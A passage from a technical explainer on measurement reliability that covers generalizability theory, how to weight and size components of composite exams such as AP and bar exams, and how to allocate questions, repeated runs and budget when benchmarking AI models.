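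A teaching example in NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory Slides* (2025), from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, has people doing three tasks, with two raters scoring each. The averages have the following sources of variance:

| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| True differences between people | 0.25 |
| People doing better on some tasks than on others | 0.05 |
| Raters favouring some people over others | 0.02 |
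| Combination of person, task and rater, plus leftover error | 0.02 |
| Differences in task difficulty | 0.02 |
| Differences in rater strictness | 0.01 |

The relative error variance, which leaves out the last two rows, is 0.09, so the coefficient for ranking people is 0.25 ÷ 0.34, or 0.74. The absolute error variance includes those rows and is 0.12, so the coefficient for comparing people with a fixed standard is lower, at 0.68. Increasing the number of tasks from three to six would raise the coefficient for ranking to 0.82, while increasing the number of raters from two to four would raise it only to 0.78.

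Some errors do not shrink at all when a test gets longer. Anand applied the theory to benchmarks on which an AI judge grades open-ended answers. If every judge scores every answer, the error in ranking the AI systems is:

relative error variance = *SQ* ÷ *q* + *SJ* ÷ *j* + *SQJ* ÷ (*q* × *j*) + *R* ÷ (*q* × *j* × *r*)

Here *q*, *j* and *r* are the numbers of questions, judges and runs. *SQ* is the variance from systems doing better on some questions than on others, *SJ* is the variance from judges favouring some systems, *SQJ* is the variance from the combination of system, question and judge, and *R* is rerun error. The *SJ* term does not contain the number of questions, so with one judge the reliability has a ceiling, however long the benchmark is.

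For questions from MT-Bench, a chatbot test, the estimated ceiling was 0.600 when the judge could be any of nine models, including one chosen for being weak, and 0.798 when it could be any of six current models. Both figures are for judges that scored one answer at a time. When judges picked the better of two answers, the ceiling rose to 0.986, although the same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

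A study can measure only the sources of error that it allows to vary. In a pilot for *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), an AI judge scored 20 responses twice and gave identical scores both times. This produced a coefficient of 1.000, but so would a bad judge that repeated its mistakes. The researchers then varied the wording of the scoring instructions, which differs between real deployments. Three wordings were too few for a precise estimate, and in 200 simulated studies the middle 90% of the estimates ranged from 0.667 to 0.988. Anand had a similar technical problem. At first, 99.8% of the repeat requests returned a stored copy of the earlier answer, so rerun error appeared to be zero.

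### Fixed or sampled components

The investigator also has to decide which features of a test would stay the same in another edition. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) analyses an essay exam that always has the same two types of task but changes its prompts and raters, so the task types are fixed and the prompts and raters are samples from larger sets. A student who does well because they happen to like this year's prompt has been lucky, but being better at one type of task than the other is a real difference in ability that would show up in every edition.

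Stratified alpha suits an exam whose components are fixed and whose questions are sampled. Lee and colleagues point out that it equals the coefficient from the corresponding design in multivariate generalizability theory, which estimates a separate true score for each component.

Alpha over components is appropriate when the components themselves are a sample. For the three components with reliabilities of 0.90 and correlations of 0.30, the figure of 0.94 describes how well their sum would hold up with new questions in the same three areas. The alpha of 0.56 is the relevant figure if somebody picked those areas from many similar ones and wants to draw conclusions about all of them. An index-maker who claims to measure performance on ten named benchmarks can treat them as fixed. But a claim about general capability extends to benchmarks outside the index, so the choice of benchmarks is also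 a source of error.

### Comparing the three theories

The report by He calculates the reliability of the same simulated composite with classical theory, generalizability theory and item response theory. Under item response theory, the composite is a weighted sum of ability estimates instead of scores.

| Weights on Tests 1 and 2 | Classical formula | Generalizability theory (multivariate) | Item response theory (tests analysed separately) | Item response theory (tests analysed jointly) |
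|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The classical and generalizability results are nearly the same. Part of the remaining difference arises because the generalizability analysis applies the weights to the average score per question, so "equal" weights amount to weighting the total scores on Test 1 and Test 2 in a ratio of 3 to 4. The report gives the covariance between the true scores in this analysis as 0.000, but the coefficients can be reproduced only if it is about 0.037, which the tests' correlation also implies.

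The item response figures are lower, and with equal weights the composite appears less reliable than Test 2 alone. The report attributes this to using ability estimates instead of scores. A larger cause is the covariance term in its error formula, which assumes that errors on the two tests correlate as strongly as the ability estimates do, at 0.77 in the separate analysis. There is little reason to expect that when the tests have different questions. Without the term, the equal-weight reliability from the separate analysis would be about 0.92, in line with the other methods. The report also fits one item response model to all 70 questions together, which gives a reliability of 0.93.

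The close agreement is limited evidence for the methods because the simulation had no day-to-day variation in test-takers' performance and no markers, and its data came from an item response model. On a real exam with essays, a reliability estimate that includes disagreement between markers could be well below one that covers only the choice of questions, even if both are calculated correctly.

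## Choosing weights: reliability against intended meaning

Mosier's formula works for any set of weights, so a builder still needs a way to choose them. The usual options are to weight components by how important the builder judges them to be, how much they add to reliability, or how well they predict an outcome outside the test. These options can lead to very different exams. Multiple choice supplies 50% to 60% of the points in AP Biology and World History, but Powers and Brennan found that the most reliable composite would take 80% or 90% of its points from multiple choice.

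### Judgement, reliability and prediction

The argument for setting weights by judgement is that a score should mean what its users take it to mean. For example, if the essay paper in an English exam is worth 70% of the marks, people who see that figure will expect the grade to reflect mostly writing, and students will plan their revision around it. But nobody can check a judgement of importance. If one expert prefers a weight of 60% and another 70%, neither can show that the other is wrong.

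By contrast, a builder can calculate reliability. Mosier argued that when there is no outside criterion to predict, choosing weights to maximise reliability is just as legitimate as "the intuitive assignment of small whole numbers". Childs and colleagues quote a similar complaint from Howard Wainer and David Thissen, who wrote in 1993 that testing programmes typically weight sections by the time they take, which usually makes the composite less reliable than it could be. A student near the pass mark is then more likely to fail by chance.

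The drawback is that the calculation uses no information about what the components measure. Connolly (1979), in *A Measurement Model Approach to the Construction of Simple Linear Composite Measures*, imagines two measures with a correlation of 0.707. If they share only the ability the investigator wants to measure, each correlates with it at 0.84 and their average at about 0.91. But the same correlation could come entirely from something irrelevant, such as skill at reading instructions, and then the average would give no information about the ability. Any weights that favour components because they correlate with each other carry this risk.

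Weighting for prediction uses outside evidence. The builder picks a criterion, such as later grades, and uses regression to find the weights that make the composite predict it best. The MET project's *Ensuring Fair and Reliable Measures of Effective Teaching* (2013) shows how strong this evidence can be. Researchers rated American teachers on classroom observations, student surveys and their students' test progress, then randomly assigned classes to some of them the next year. Students of higher-rated teachers learned more, by about the predicted amount.

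The composite that best predicted progress on state tests gave most of its weight to teachers' earlier results on those same tests. Composites that gave state tests only 33% to 50% of the weight did nearly as well, predicted progress on more demanding tests somewhat better, and offered the best mix of predictive power and year-to-year stability. *A Composite Estimator of Effective Teaching* (Mihaly, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2013), a technical report on the same project, found that the best weights depended strongly on the criterion, and that most of the weight tended to go to whichever measure resembled it. Choosing a criterion is therefore also a judgement about what matters, though a less visible one than choosing the weights directly.

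### Weights for maximum reliability

To find the most reliable weights for any number of components, write the weights as a column, *w*, and put the variances and covariances of the scores in a table, or matrix, *C*. A second matrix, *E*, has the components' error variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, on the assumption that errors are uncorrelated. Subtracting gives *T* = *C* − *E*, which contains the variances and covariances of the true scores. The derivation is short:

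1. The composite's true variance is *w*′*Tw* and its error variance is *w*′*Ew*, where *w*′ is the same list of weights written as a row.
2. If λ is the ratio of true variance to error variance, the reliability is λ ÷ (1 + λ), so the most reliable weights are those with the highest λ.
3. At the maximum, a tiny change in any weight leaves λ unchanged. Setting the derivatives to zero gives *Tw* = λ*Ew*.

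Statistical software can solve equations of this form, called generalised eigenvalue problems. There are generally as many solutions as components, and the builder wants the one with the largest λ.

The answer is simpler when all the components measure a single ability, or factor. Each score is then the factor multiplied by the component's loading, plus error. The loading is the number of points by which the score rises for each standard deviation of the factor. The true-score covariance of two components is the product of their loadings, so each row of *Tw* equals that component's loading multiplied by a sum that is the same for every component. The equation reduces to:

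best weight = constant × loading ÷ error variance

A standardised component with a reliability of *r* has a loading of √*r* and an error variance of 1 − *r*. Dividing the loading by the error variance gives 13.8 for a reliability of 0.93 (0.96 ÷ 0.07) and 2.8 for a reliability of 0.70 (0.84 ÷ 0.30), so the more reliable component gets about five times the weight.

Tests that measure one ability with different loadings and errors are called congeneric. Penev and Raykov (2006), in *On the relationship between maximal reliability and maximal validity of linear composites*, conclude that the same weights maximise both reliability and validity only for congeneric tests. When the components measure partly different things, the one-factor formula can be misleading. A one-factor analysis counts any skill that only the essays measure as error, so the formula gives the essay section less weight for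 measuring it.

According to Mosier, reliability is highest when each component's weight is proportional to the weighted sum of its correlations with the other components and inversely proportional to its error variance. The correlations matter because components with uncorrelated errors can correlate only through their true scores. Each weight depends on the others, so a builder would have to start with a guess and improve it step by step.

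Mosier's verbal rule is also only approximate. For standardised components, it divides by error variance, which is 1 minus the component's reliability, but the exact divisor is the composite's reliability minus the component's reliability. The difference can be large. Suppose a multiple-choice section has a reliability of 0.93, an essay section has a reliability of 0.70, and their correlation is 0.72. Mosier's verbal rule would put 67% of the weight on multiple choice, but the optimum is 84%.

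For two components, no guessing is necessary. If *r* is their correlation, *r*A and *r*B are their reliabilities, and B has a weight of 1, the best weight for A is the positive solution of a quadratic equation equivalent to Mosier's:

*r* × (1 − *r*A) × *w*² + (*r*B − *r*A) × *w* − *r* × (1 − *r*B) = 0

Mosier saw no way to solve the general equation exactly for more than two components, and thought it had more theoretical than practical value. Computers can now solve it for more components.

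For He's two simulated tests, the equation gives standardised weights of 0.33 and 0.67. Dividing each by its test's standard deviation gives raw-score weights of 0.47 and 0.53. These produce a reliability of 0.9344, compared with 0.9343 for adding the scores. Any raw-score weight between 0.3 and 0.6 on Test 1 keeps the reliability within 0.005 of the maximum, so the builder can choose a weight in that range for its meaning and lose almost no reliability.

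Reliability can also fall slowly on one side of the optimum and quickly on the other. In the multiple-choice and essay example, reliability is 0.938 at the optimum and 0.930 with all the weight on multiple choice, but it drops to 0.892 with equal weights and 0.807 with 25% of the weight on multiple choice.

### Equal weights as a default

Equal weights require no reliability estimates, cannot be distorted by the quirks of one sample, and let anyone recalculate the score. The *easyCBM* reading composite for American schoolchildren is a simple average of three standardised scores, and *Reliability of Reading Composite Scores* (2026) reports reliabilities between 0.842 and 0.972 for it from kindergarten to eighth grade.

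The best argument for equal weights is that other weights often make little difference. Childs and colleagues quote Wang and Stanley's 1970 review, which concluded that two composites of many positively correlated components are almost perfectly correlated even if their weights are random. Suppose all the components have the same standard deviation and correlate at 0.5 with each other, and a builder triples the weight of half of them. The new composite correlates at 0.96 with the equally weighted one if there are two components, and at 0.994 if there are 20.

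Benton (2018), in *Exploring the relationship between optimal methods of item scoring and selection*, rescored 515 Cambridge Assessment exams using several methods designed to increase reliability, then checked how well the new scores predicted candidates' results in all their other exams. Each exam had at least 5,000 candidates and typically about 30 questions. Weighting the questions to maximise alpha raised it by 0.014 in the median exam, but raised the correlation with other results by less than 0.001. Even weights fitted directly to those other results raised the correlation by only about 0.012.

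Benton's explanation is that a question can correlate highly with the rest of an exam either because it measures the subject accurately or because it repeats what the other questions already measure. Extra weight on a redundant question adds little. These results show that gains in estimated reliability may bring little practical benefit. They do not show that the original weights were right, because Benton's criterion was general achievement, which a chemistry exam is not meant to measure.

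The argument is weaker for composites with only a few components. Wang and Stanley found that weights matter most when the components are few and relatively independent, as they are when someone combines two exam papers. According to Connolly, Gulliksen recommended considering unequal weights only for composites of fewer than ten measures. In Connolly's account, Wainer claimed in 1976 that weights in linear models "don't make no nevermind", and two years later a critic showed that Wainer had underestimated the loss from equal weights by a factor of two.

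Connolly objects to using equal weights as a routine. A builder who never sets out what each component is supposed to measure has no way to discover that one of them is bad, and giving a bad component equal weight can do real damage. *Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity* (2017) shows that adding a second test to a hiring procedure with equal weights can make its predictions worse than those of the first test alone. For example, if standardised scores on two uncorrelated tests correlate with job performance at 0.50 and 0.10, their sum correlates with it at only 0.42.

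Equal weights are a sensible default when a composite has many similar components. With two or three dissimilar ones, the builder has to decide what the composite is meant to measure.

### The target composite

Kane and Case (2004), in *The Reliability and Validity of Weighted Composite Scores*, offer a way to use reliability without letting it determine what the score means. The builder first chooses the weights that would be right if the tests had no measurement error. These weights, applied to the true scores, define the target composite. The builder then looks for the weights on the observed scores that make their composite correlate as highly as possible with the target. Kane and Case treat this correlation as the composite's validity. Lord and Woodbury (1955), in *The Most Reliable Composite Score*, had also specified the composite's true score in advance.

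The target weights and the best observed weights usually differ because some components contain more error than others. Kane and Case found that giving extra weight to the more reliable test tends to improve the composite's reliability and, up to a point, its match with the target, after which the match gets worse.

The multiple-choice and essay example shows why. Both sections are standardised, and the target gives equal weight to their true scores. With 75% of the observed weight on multiple choice, the calculation is:

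- The target's variance is 0.93 + 0.70 + 2 × 0.72 = 3.07.
- The observed composite's variance is 0.75² + 0.25² + 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.72 = 0.895.
- Their covariance is 0.75 × (0.93 + 0.72) + 0.25 × (0.72 + 0.70) = 1.5925.
- Their correlation is 1.5925 ÷ √(0.895 × 3.07) = 0.961.

This correlation is the product of two others:

match with target = √reliability × correlation between the composite's true score and the target

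| Weight on multiple choice | Reliability | Correlation of the composite's true score with the target | Correlation of the observed composite with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.700 | 0.969 | 0.810 |
| 50% | 0.892 | 1.000 | 0.945 |
| 75% | 0.935 | 0.994 | 0.961 |
| 85% | 0.938 | 0.988 | 0.957 |
| 100% | 0.930 | 0.977 | 0.942 |

With 50% of the weight on multiple choice, the composite measures the intended mix, but with a lot of error from the essays. Moving weight to multiple choice reduces that error quickly and at first changes the mix only slightly. With error included, the score tracks the intended mix most closely at 73%, while reliability keeps rising until 84%. Between 73% and 84%, adding weight to multiple choice makes the score more reliable but a worse measure of the intended mix.

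The choice between 73% and 84% makes very little difference here, because the two sections' true scores correlate at 0.89. If the observed scores correlated at only 0.30, the conflict between reliability and intended meaning would be serious. The most reliable composite would put 92% of the weight on multiple choice and correlate at 0.857 with the target. Equal weights would raise that correlation to 0.926, and putting 60% on multiple choice would give the highest value, 0.935. Benton quotes Kane and Case's warning that choosing weights purely to maximise reliability is generally a bad strategy when the tests are meant to measure distinct skills.

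A target composite also assumes that strength in one component can make up for weakness in another. Kane and Case considered this reasonable for the verbal and quantitative parts of a college admissions test. Where it is unreasonable, as with a pilot's knowledge of the rules and ability to land, each component needs its own pass mark.

Susan Case applied the argument to American bar exams in The Bar Examiner's *The Testing Column* (2008). Reliability was 0.90 for the multiple-choice part, the Multistate Bar Examination, and 0.72 for the written part, and the two parts correlated at 0.60. Most jurisdictions gave multiple choice 40% to 50% of the weight. Case recommended at least 50%, whether the target treated the two parts as equally important or the written part as twice as important.

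The formulas support this for both targets. The best weight on multiple choice is 63% if the parts are equally important and 53% if the written part counts double. But it falls below 50% if the written part is more than two and a half times as important, so Case goes too far in saying that the recommendation holds regardless of people's beliefs about relative importance. The formula also gives a reliability of 0.88 at a weight of 50%, slightly lower than the 0.90 Case states, and reaches 0.90 only at a weight of 60%.

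On these figures, a jurisdiction that cared only about the skills in the written part should still give multiple choice about 32% of the weight. The composite would then correlate with true written skill at 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the written score alone. An indirect measure can be more accurate than a direct one if it contains much less error. Case compares this to judging the productivity of lakes by how fast their walleye grow.

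Relying on such a substitute is risky because its value depends on the correlation between the two skills. If candidates responded to the new weights by practising multiple choice and neglecting their writing, the correlation could fall, and the weights would no longer be the best. The gain is also an average over candidates, so someone who writes well but does badly on multiple choice will get a lower score than their writing deserves.

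### Reliability as a ceiling on prediction

Lawrence Rudner (2001) examined composites whose target is an outside criterion. Childs and colleagues describe his case of a multiple-choice section that is more reliable than a written section but less closely related to the criterion. According to He, Rudner showed that a composite's predictive validity can rise while its reliability falls, provided the components are not highly correlated. In He's account, this contrasts with the traditional view that the square root of reliability sets an upper limit on validity.

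The two are compatible, however. *Enhancing Predictive Power by Unamalgamating Multi-item Scales* gives Spearman's formula, from which the limit follows:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the criterion)

Since a true correlation cannot exceed 1, the observed correlation cannot exceed √reliability. But the formula sets a ceiling, and most scores are far below it. Suppose that grades in a college writing course correlate at 0.40 with the multiple-choice section from the earlier example and at 0.55 with the essays:

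| Weight on multiple choice | Reliability | Ceiling (√reliability) | Correlation with course grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.938 | 0.969 | 0.438 |
| 50% | 0.892 | 0.945 | 0.512 |
| 25% | 0.807 | 0.898 | 0.542 |
| 0% | 0.700 | 0.837 | 0.550 |

As weight moves to the essays, the ceiling falls but the predictions improve, because the composite's true score becomes more relevant to the course. This happens here even though the sections correlate fairly highly, at 0.72.

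Benton found the same pattern in real exams by halving their length in different ways. Choosing the questions that maximised alpha gave a median alpha of 0.862 and a median correlation of 0.783 with candidates' other results. Choosing the questions with the highest covariance with the total score gave a lower alpha, 0.846, but a higher correlation, 0.795. Random selection gave the lowest alpha, 0.799, and the lowest correlation, 0.770, so reliability still mattered.

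Higher reliability is sure to improve prediction only if the true score stays the same. Reweighting usually changes the true score, but adding questions of the same kind does not. Doubling the number of essays in the writing exam would raise the reliability of the essay score from 0.70 to 0.82, and its correlation with course grades from 0.55 to about 0.60.

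## Dividing questions and testing time among components

After settling the weights, a builder has to decide how long each component should be. Money or testing time limits the total number of questions. Dividing them equally among the components is simple, but it usually leaves more error in the composite than necessary.

### The best split for a fixed budget

Suppose each component's score is the average of its question scores, and the composite is the weighted sum of those averages. If errors are uncorrelated, then:

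composite error variance = Σ (*w*² × *s*² ÷ *n*)

Here *n* is the number of questions in a component, and *s* is the per-question standard deviation, which is the standard error the component would have if it contained only one question. The best split follows in three steps:

1. One more question lowers the error variance by about *w*² × *s*² ÷ *n*², so each new question helps less than the last.
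2. If a question costs *c*, the reduction per unit of budget is *w*² × *s*² ÷ (*n*² × *c*).
3. As long as this figure is higher for one component than for another, moving budget to the first lowers the total error. At the best split, the figure is the same for every component.

Solving for *n* gives the rule:

best number of questions = constant × *w* × *s* ÷ √*c*

Statisticians use the name Neyman allocation for the version without costs, and *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) credits it to Jerzy Neyman's 1934 work.

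For example, suppose a builder can afford 400 questions, all equally noisy and equally costly, for two components with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The rule gives 300 questions to the first and 100 to the second. If *s* is 0.5, which is typical of a right-or-wrong question that a test-taker has an even chance of getting right, the possible splits compare as follows:

| Questions in the two components | Error variance compared with the best split | Standard error (percentage points) |
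|---|---|---|
| 200 and 200 | 25% higher | 2.8 |
| 250 and 150 | 7% higher | 2.6 |
| 300 and 100 | – | 2.5 |
| 350 and 50 | 14% higher | 2.7 |
| 390 and 10 | 208% higher | 4.4 |

The 300/100 split has 20% less error variance than the equal split, which would need 500 questions to match it. It also gives every question the same weight in the composite, since 0.75 ÷ 300 equals 0.25 ÷ 100. Small departures from the optimal split add little error variance. Giving the lighter component only a handful of questions adds much more, because those questions then carry a quarter of the weight.

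The per-question standard deviation matters as much as the weight. For right-or-wrong questions, it is about 0.5 when test-takers get half of them right, but only 0.22 when they get 95% right. If an index averages percentages with equal weights, an easy benchmark therefore needs fewer than half as many questions as a hard one. But if the models' scores have a standard deviation of 2 points on the easy benchmark and 20 on the hard one, standardising them gives the easy benchmark ten times the hard one's nominal weight, and it then needs more than four times as many questions.

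### When some questions cost more

Suppose that questions in the component with a weight of 0.25 cost 100 times as much as the others. If a cheap question costs one unit, a 300/100 split costs 10,300 units. Under the rule, there should be 30 cheap questions for each costly one, so the same budget should buy about 2,400 cheap questions and 79 costly ones. This reduces the error variance by 59% compared with the 300/100 split.

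If the heavier component has the costly questions, the best split for the same money as 300 and 100 questions is 291 in the heavier component and 1,000 in the lighter one, which lowers the error variance by 20%. The rule divides by the square root of the cost per question, so a component with costly questions gets fewer of them but still takes more of the money. In the first case, the component with a quarter of the weight takes 77% of the budget.

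AI benchmarks vary widely in cost. The cheapest benchmark in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) averages $13 per evaluation. Its researchers did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on a web-browsing benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at about $800. A single task can also be expensive. On AA-Briefcase, a knowledge-work benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports $17.79 per task for Claude Opus 5 and $22.30 for Claude Fable 5.

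Costs also depend on the model. A full run of the 77 tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) costs about $285 with Hunyuan hy4 and $30,581 with GPT-6 Astra, or roughly $4 and $400 per task. All the models in an index should answer the same questions, so *c* should be the cost of running every model on one more question. The most expensive models account for most of that cost.

### Estimating the noise first

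A builder knows the weights and can usually look up how much time or money each question takes, but has to estimate the per-question standard deviations. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that AI evaluations need a theory of capability, proposes a procedure for dividing repeated queries among questions. The evaluator first queries the model a few times on each question, uses the results to estimate how much performance varies on each one, and then divides the remaining queries in proportion to those estimates. The same approach works for dividing questions among components.

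If the pilot is small, however, noise in its estimates can make Neyman allocation less efficient than an equal split. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites this result from Cai and Rafi (2024). A component that by chance looks more consistent in the pilot than it really is will get too few questions.

Even with good estimates, the gain may be modest. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) groups a pool of questions by how much another model's answers vary in meaning. An equal split between the groups reduced the mean squared error to 90.9% of its value under random selection from the whole pool. An approximate Neyman split reduced it to 83.7%, about 8% less than the equal split. There is more to gain when weights or costs differ widely between components, as in the examples above, and a builder knows the weights and costs without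 running a pilot.

### Setting testing time and weights together

If a component's score is a total instead of an average, lengthening it also makes it count for more, so the builder has to adjust the weight at the same time. Lord and Woodbury solved for testing times and weights together, with the composite's true score fixed in advance. They found that the best weight for each test, apart from its sign, depends only on the test's standard error of measurement at unit time. A short derivation shows why:

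1. Compared with a one-hour test, a test lasting *t* hours has *t* times the true score and *t* times the error variance.
2. If the target composite gives the skill a weight of *W*, the weight on the test's total has to be *W* ÷ *t*.
3. With *e* as the standard error of the one-hour test, the composite's error variance is Σ (*W*² × *e*² ÷ *t*). For a fixed total time, this is lowest when each *t* is proportional to *W* × *e*.
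4. The weight on the total, *W* ÷ *t*, is then proportional to 1 ÷ *e*.

A skill's importance cancels out of the last step because it has already determined the testing time. A skill that matters twice as much gets twice as many hours of testing, but each point on its test keeps the same weight.

Suppose an exam lasts three hours, its two skills matter equally, and an hour of essays has twice the standard error of an hour of multiple choice. The essays should get two hours and multiple choice one. If both sections award the same number of points per hour, each essay point should count half as much as a multiple-choice point, so that the skills stay equally weighted. This split gives 10% less error variance than an hour and a half of each. Because the weights of the skills are fixed, the larger error in the essays is a reason to give them more time, whereas a test builder who only wanted high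 reliability would give them less weight.

Novick and Woodbury (1967), in *Maximizing the Validity of a Test Battery*, solved the corresponding problem for a composite meant to predict an outside criterion. Their method covers cases in which some tests get no time. When the target gives every skill some weight, however, every test must get some time, because a test's error grows without limit as its length approaches zero.

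### Multiple choice and essays in AP exams

Powers and Brennan (2009), in *Multivariate Generalizability Analyses of Mixed-Format Advanced Placement Exams*, calculated what would happen to two real exams if their weights and lengths changed. They used results from 20,000 students in each subject. The Biology exam had 100 multiple-choice questions, which supplied 60% of the points, and four essay questions. World History had 70 multiple-choice questions, which supplied 50%, and three essay questions. Each exam lasted about three hours.

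To keep the testing time roughly constant, they exchanged one essay question for 30 multiple-choice questions in Biology and for 50 in World History. The table gives the reliability of the composite for ranking students:

| Exam and length | Multiple choice 60% of points | 50% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, 100 multiple-choice and 4 essay questions | 0.934 | 0.919 | 0.898 |
| Biology, 130 and 3 | 0.927 | 0.904 | 0.874 |
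| Biology, 70 and 5 | 0.931 | 0.923 | 0.910 |
| World History, 70 and 3 | 0.898 | 0.879 | 0.852 |
| World History, 120 and 2 | 0.890 | 0.853 | 0.808 |

In Biology, cutting the multiple-choice share from 60% to 40% lowers reliability from 0.934 to 0.898, while replacing an essay question with 30 multiple-choice questions lowers it only to 0.927. In World History, at the actual share of 50%, replacing an essay question with 50 multiple-choice questions lowers reliability from 0.879 to 0.853, and cutting the multiple-choice share to 40% lowers it by about the same amount.

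Replacing essay questions with multiple-choice questions makes the Biology exam less reliable, even though multiple choice is the more reliable type. The exchange lowers the multiple-choice error variance from 21.9 to 16.8 but raises the essay error variance from 34.3 to 45.8, because the essays still carry 40% of the points and there are now only three of them.

The allocation rule leads to the same conclusion. With Powers and Brennan's variance estimates and rates of exchange, the best lengths for the actual weights are 93 multiple-choice and 4.2 essay questions in Biology, and 65 and 3.1 in World History. Both exams were very close to these lengths. If multiple choice supplied only 40% of the points in Biology, the best lengths would be about 54 multiple-choice and 5.5 essay questions, which is why the version with five essay questions does best in the last column.

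The weights were much further from the most reliable weights, which give multiple choice 80% to 90% of the points. Powers and Brennan's estimates imply that giving it 80% would produce a reliability of about 0.946 in Biology and 0.909 in World History, with no change in either exam's length. Reliability would increase more in World History because its essay section is less reliable, at 0.686 compared with 0.769 in Biology.

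Powers and Brennan doubt that test developers would let essays fall below 40% of the points, even for higher reliability, but they do not say why. Their reason for not shifting far toward essays is that a fourth essay question in World History would leave time for only 20 multiple-choice questions, which would probably cover too little of the course.

In these two subjects, there is only weak evidence that the essays measure something different, which would help justify including them. Powers and Brennan's estimates imply that true scores on the two sections correlate at 0.98 in Biology and 0.93 in World History. Andrews, Kolen and Lee (2011), in *Measurement Error Variability for Advanced Placement (AP) Composite Scores and Grades*, tried to model the sections as separate abilities but had to give up in both subjects because the correlation was too high. Lukhele, Thissen and Wainer (1993),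 in *On the Relative Value of Multiple-Choice, Constructed Response, and Examinee-Selected Items*, concluded that the written parts of the AP exams in Chemistry and US History added little information to the multiple-choice parts.

However, as with the bar exams, the correlations might fall if essays counted for less and students neglected their writing. The optimum is also uncertain. Only one person marked each answer, so Powers and Brennan could not separate a student's luck with the question from luck with the marker.

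The AP figures also show that essay questions need much more testing time than multiple-choice questions to reach the same reliability. The Biology exam would need about 17 essay questions to match the reliability of its 100 multiple-choice questions. One essay takes as long as 30 multiple-choice questions, so the essays would take five times as long, or about seven hours. World History would need 11 essay questions to match its 70 multiple-choice questions, and the essays would take eight times as long.

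### New questions or repeated runs

An evaluator of AI models can also spend the budget on running the same questions again. For one model, the error variance of a benchmark score is:

error variance = *B* ÷ *n* + *V* ÷ (*n* × *R*)

*B* is the variance between questions, meaning how much the model's chance of success differs from one question to another. *V* is the variance between runs on the same question, and *R* is the number of runs. If *B* is 0.15 and *V* is 0.10, the options are:

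| Design | Total runs | Error variance | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 questions, 5 runs each | 200 | 0.00425 | 6.5 |
| 40 questions, endless runs | – | 0.00375 | 6.1 |
| 80 questions, 1 run each | 80 | 0.0031 | 5.6 |
| 200 questions, 1 run each | 200 | 0.00125 | 3.5 |

Running 80 questions once gives a more precise score than running 40 questions five times, and it takes 80 runs instead of 200. The score from the 40 questions would be less precise no matter how many times they were repeated.

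Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, therefore recommend using as many questions as possible before repeating any. In their example, the variance between questions is five times the variance between runs, and the evaluator can make 400 runs. Running 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 questions 40 times each. But the paper also gives a standard error formula that treats every run as a new question. For 40 questions run five times each, that formula would give an error variance of 0.00125 instead of 0.00425.

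The benefit of repeated runs depends on the benchmark. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model either passed or failed all five runs on 80% of the problems, so there was little randomness to average out. Unlimited repeats would narrow the median model's confidence interval by 14%, and no model's by more than 23%. These runs used a temperature of 0.3, and a higher temperature would produce more randomness for repeats to average out. On GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, Mustahsan and colleagues found that only 30% of the variance in GPT-4o's results on the hardest questions was between questions. Unlimited repeats could cut the error variance there to less than a third.

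New questions may also cost far more than new runs, because somebody has to write and check them. Zhou and colleagues give the best number of runs per question as:

best *R* = √((*V* ÷ *B*) × (cost of a new question ÷ cost of a run))

With the variances in the table, five runs are best if a new question costs about 38 times as much as a run. For the programming problems, where *V* is smaller relative to *B*, the figure is about 88. The formula does not include the component's weight, so a builder can first choose the number of runs for each component and then use the weights to decide how many questions each one gets.

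Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes a stronger case for repeats. When two similar models are compared, much of the question-sampling error cancels out, but the rerun error does not. Across many pairs of models, Wang found that the rerun error was typically larger than the remaining question-sampling error. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, a model scoring 50% needs a lead of about 11 points to be significantly ahead if the analysis ignores that both models answered the same problems. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces the required lead to 8 points, and averaging over repeated runs as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

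The same change can reverse the earlier result. Suppose two models each have the variances in the table and their chances of success on each question correlate at 0.9. The difference between their scores then has a variance of 2 × 0.15 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.03 between questions and 0.20 between runs. Its error variance is 0.0018 for 40 questions run five times and 0.0029 for 80 questions run once. The five runs of 40 questions give the smaller error variance whenever the correlation is above 0.6.

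Running 200 different questions once would still give a lower error variance than either, at 0.0012. For a fixed number of runs, new questions are never worse than repeats if they cost nothing extra. Wang's result means that the disadvantage of repeats is much smaller when comparing similar models, so they are worthwhile once an evaluator has run out of questions.

### How short a benchmark can be

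When each task costs tens of dollars, an evaluator may want to run only part of a benchmark. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) replayed complete public results to see how soon a partial run would show which of two AI agents scores higher on the full set. Huang allowed at most 5% wrong conclusions in either direction, required every group of tasks to be represented, and let no more than a quarter of the comparisons remain undecided.

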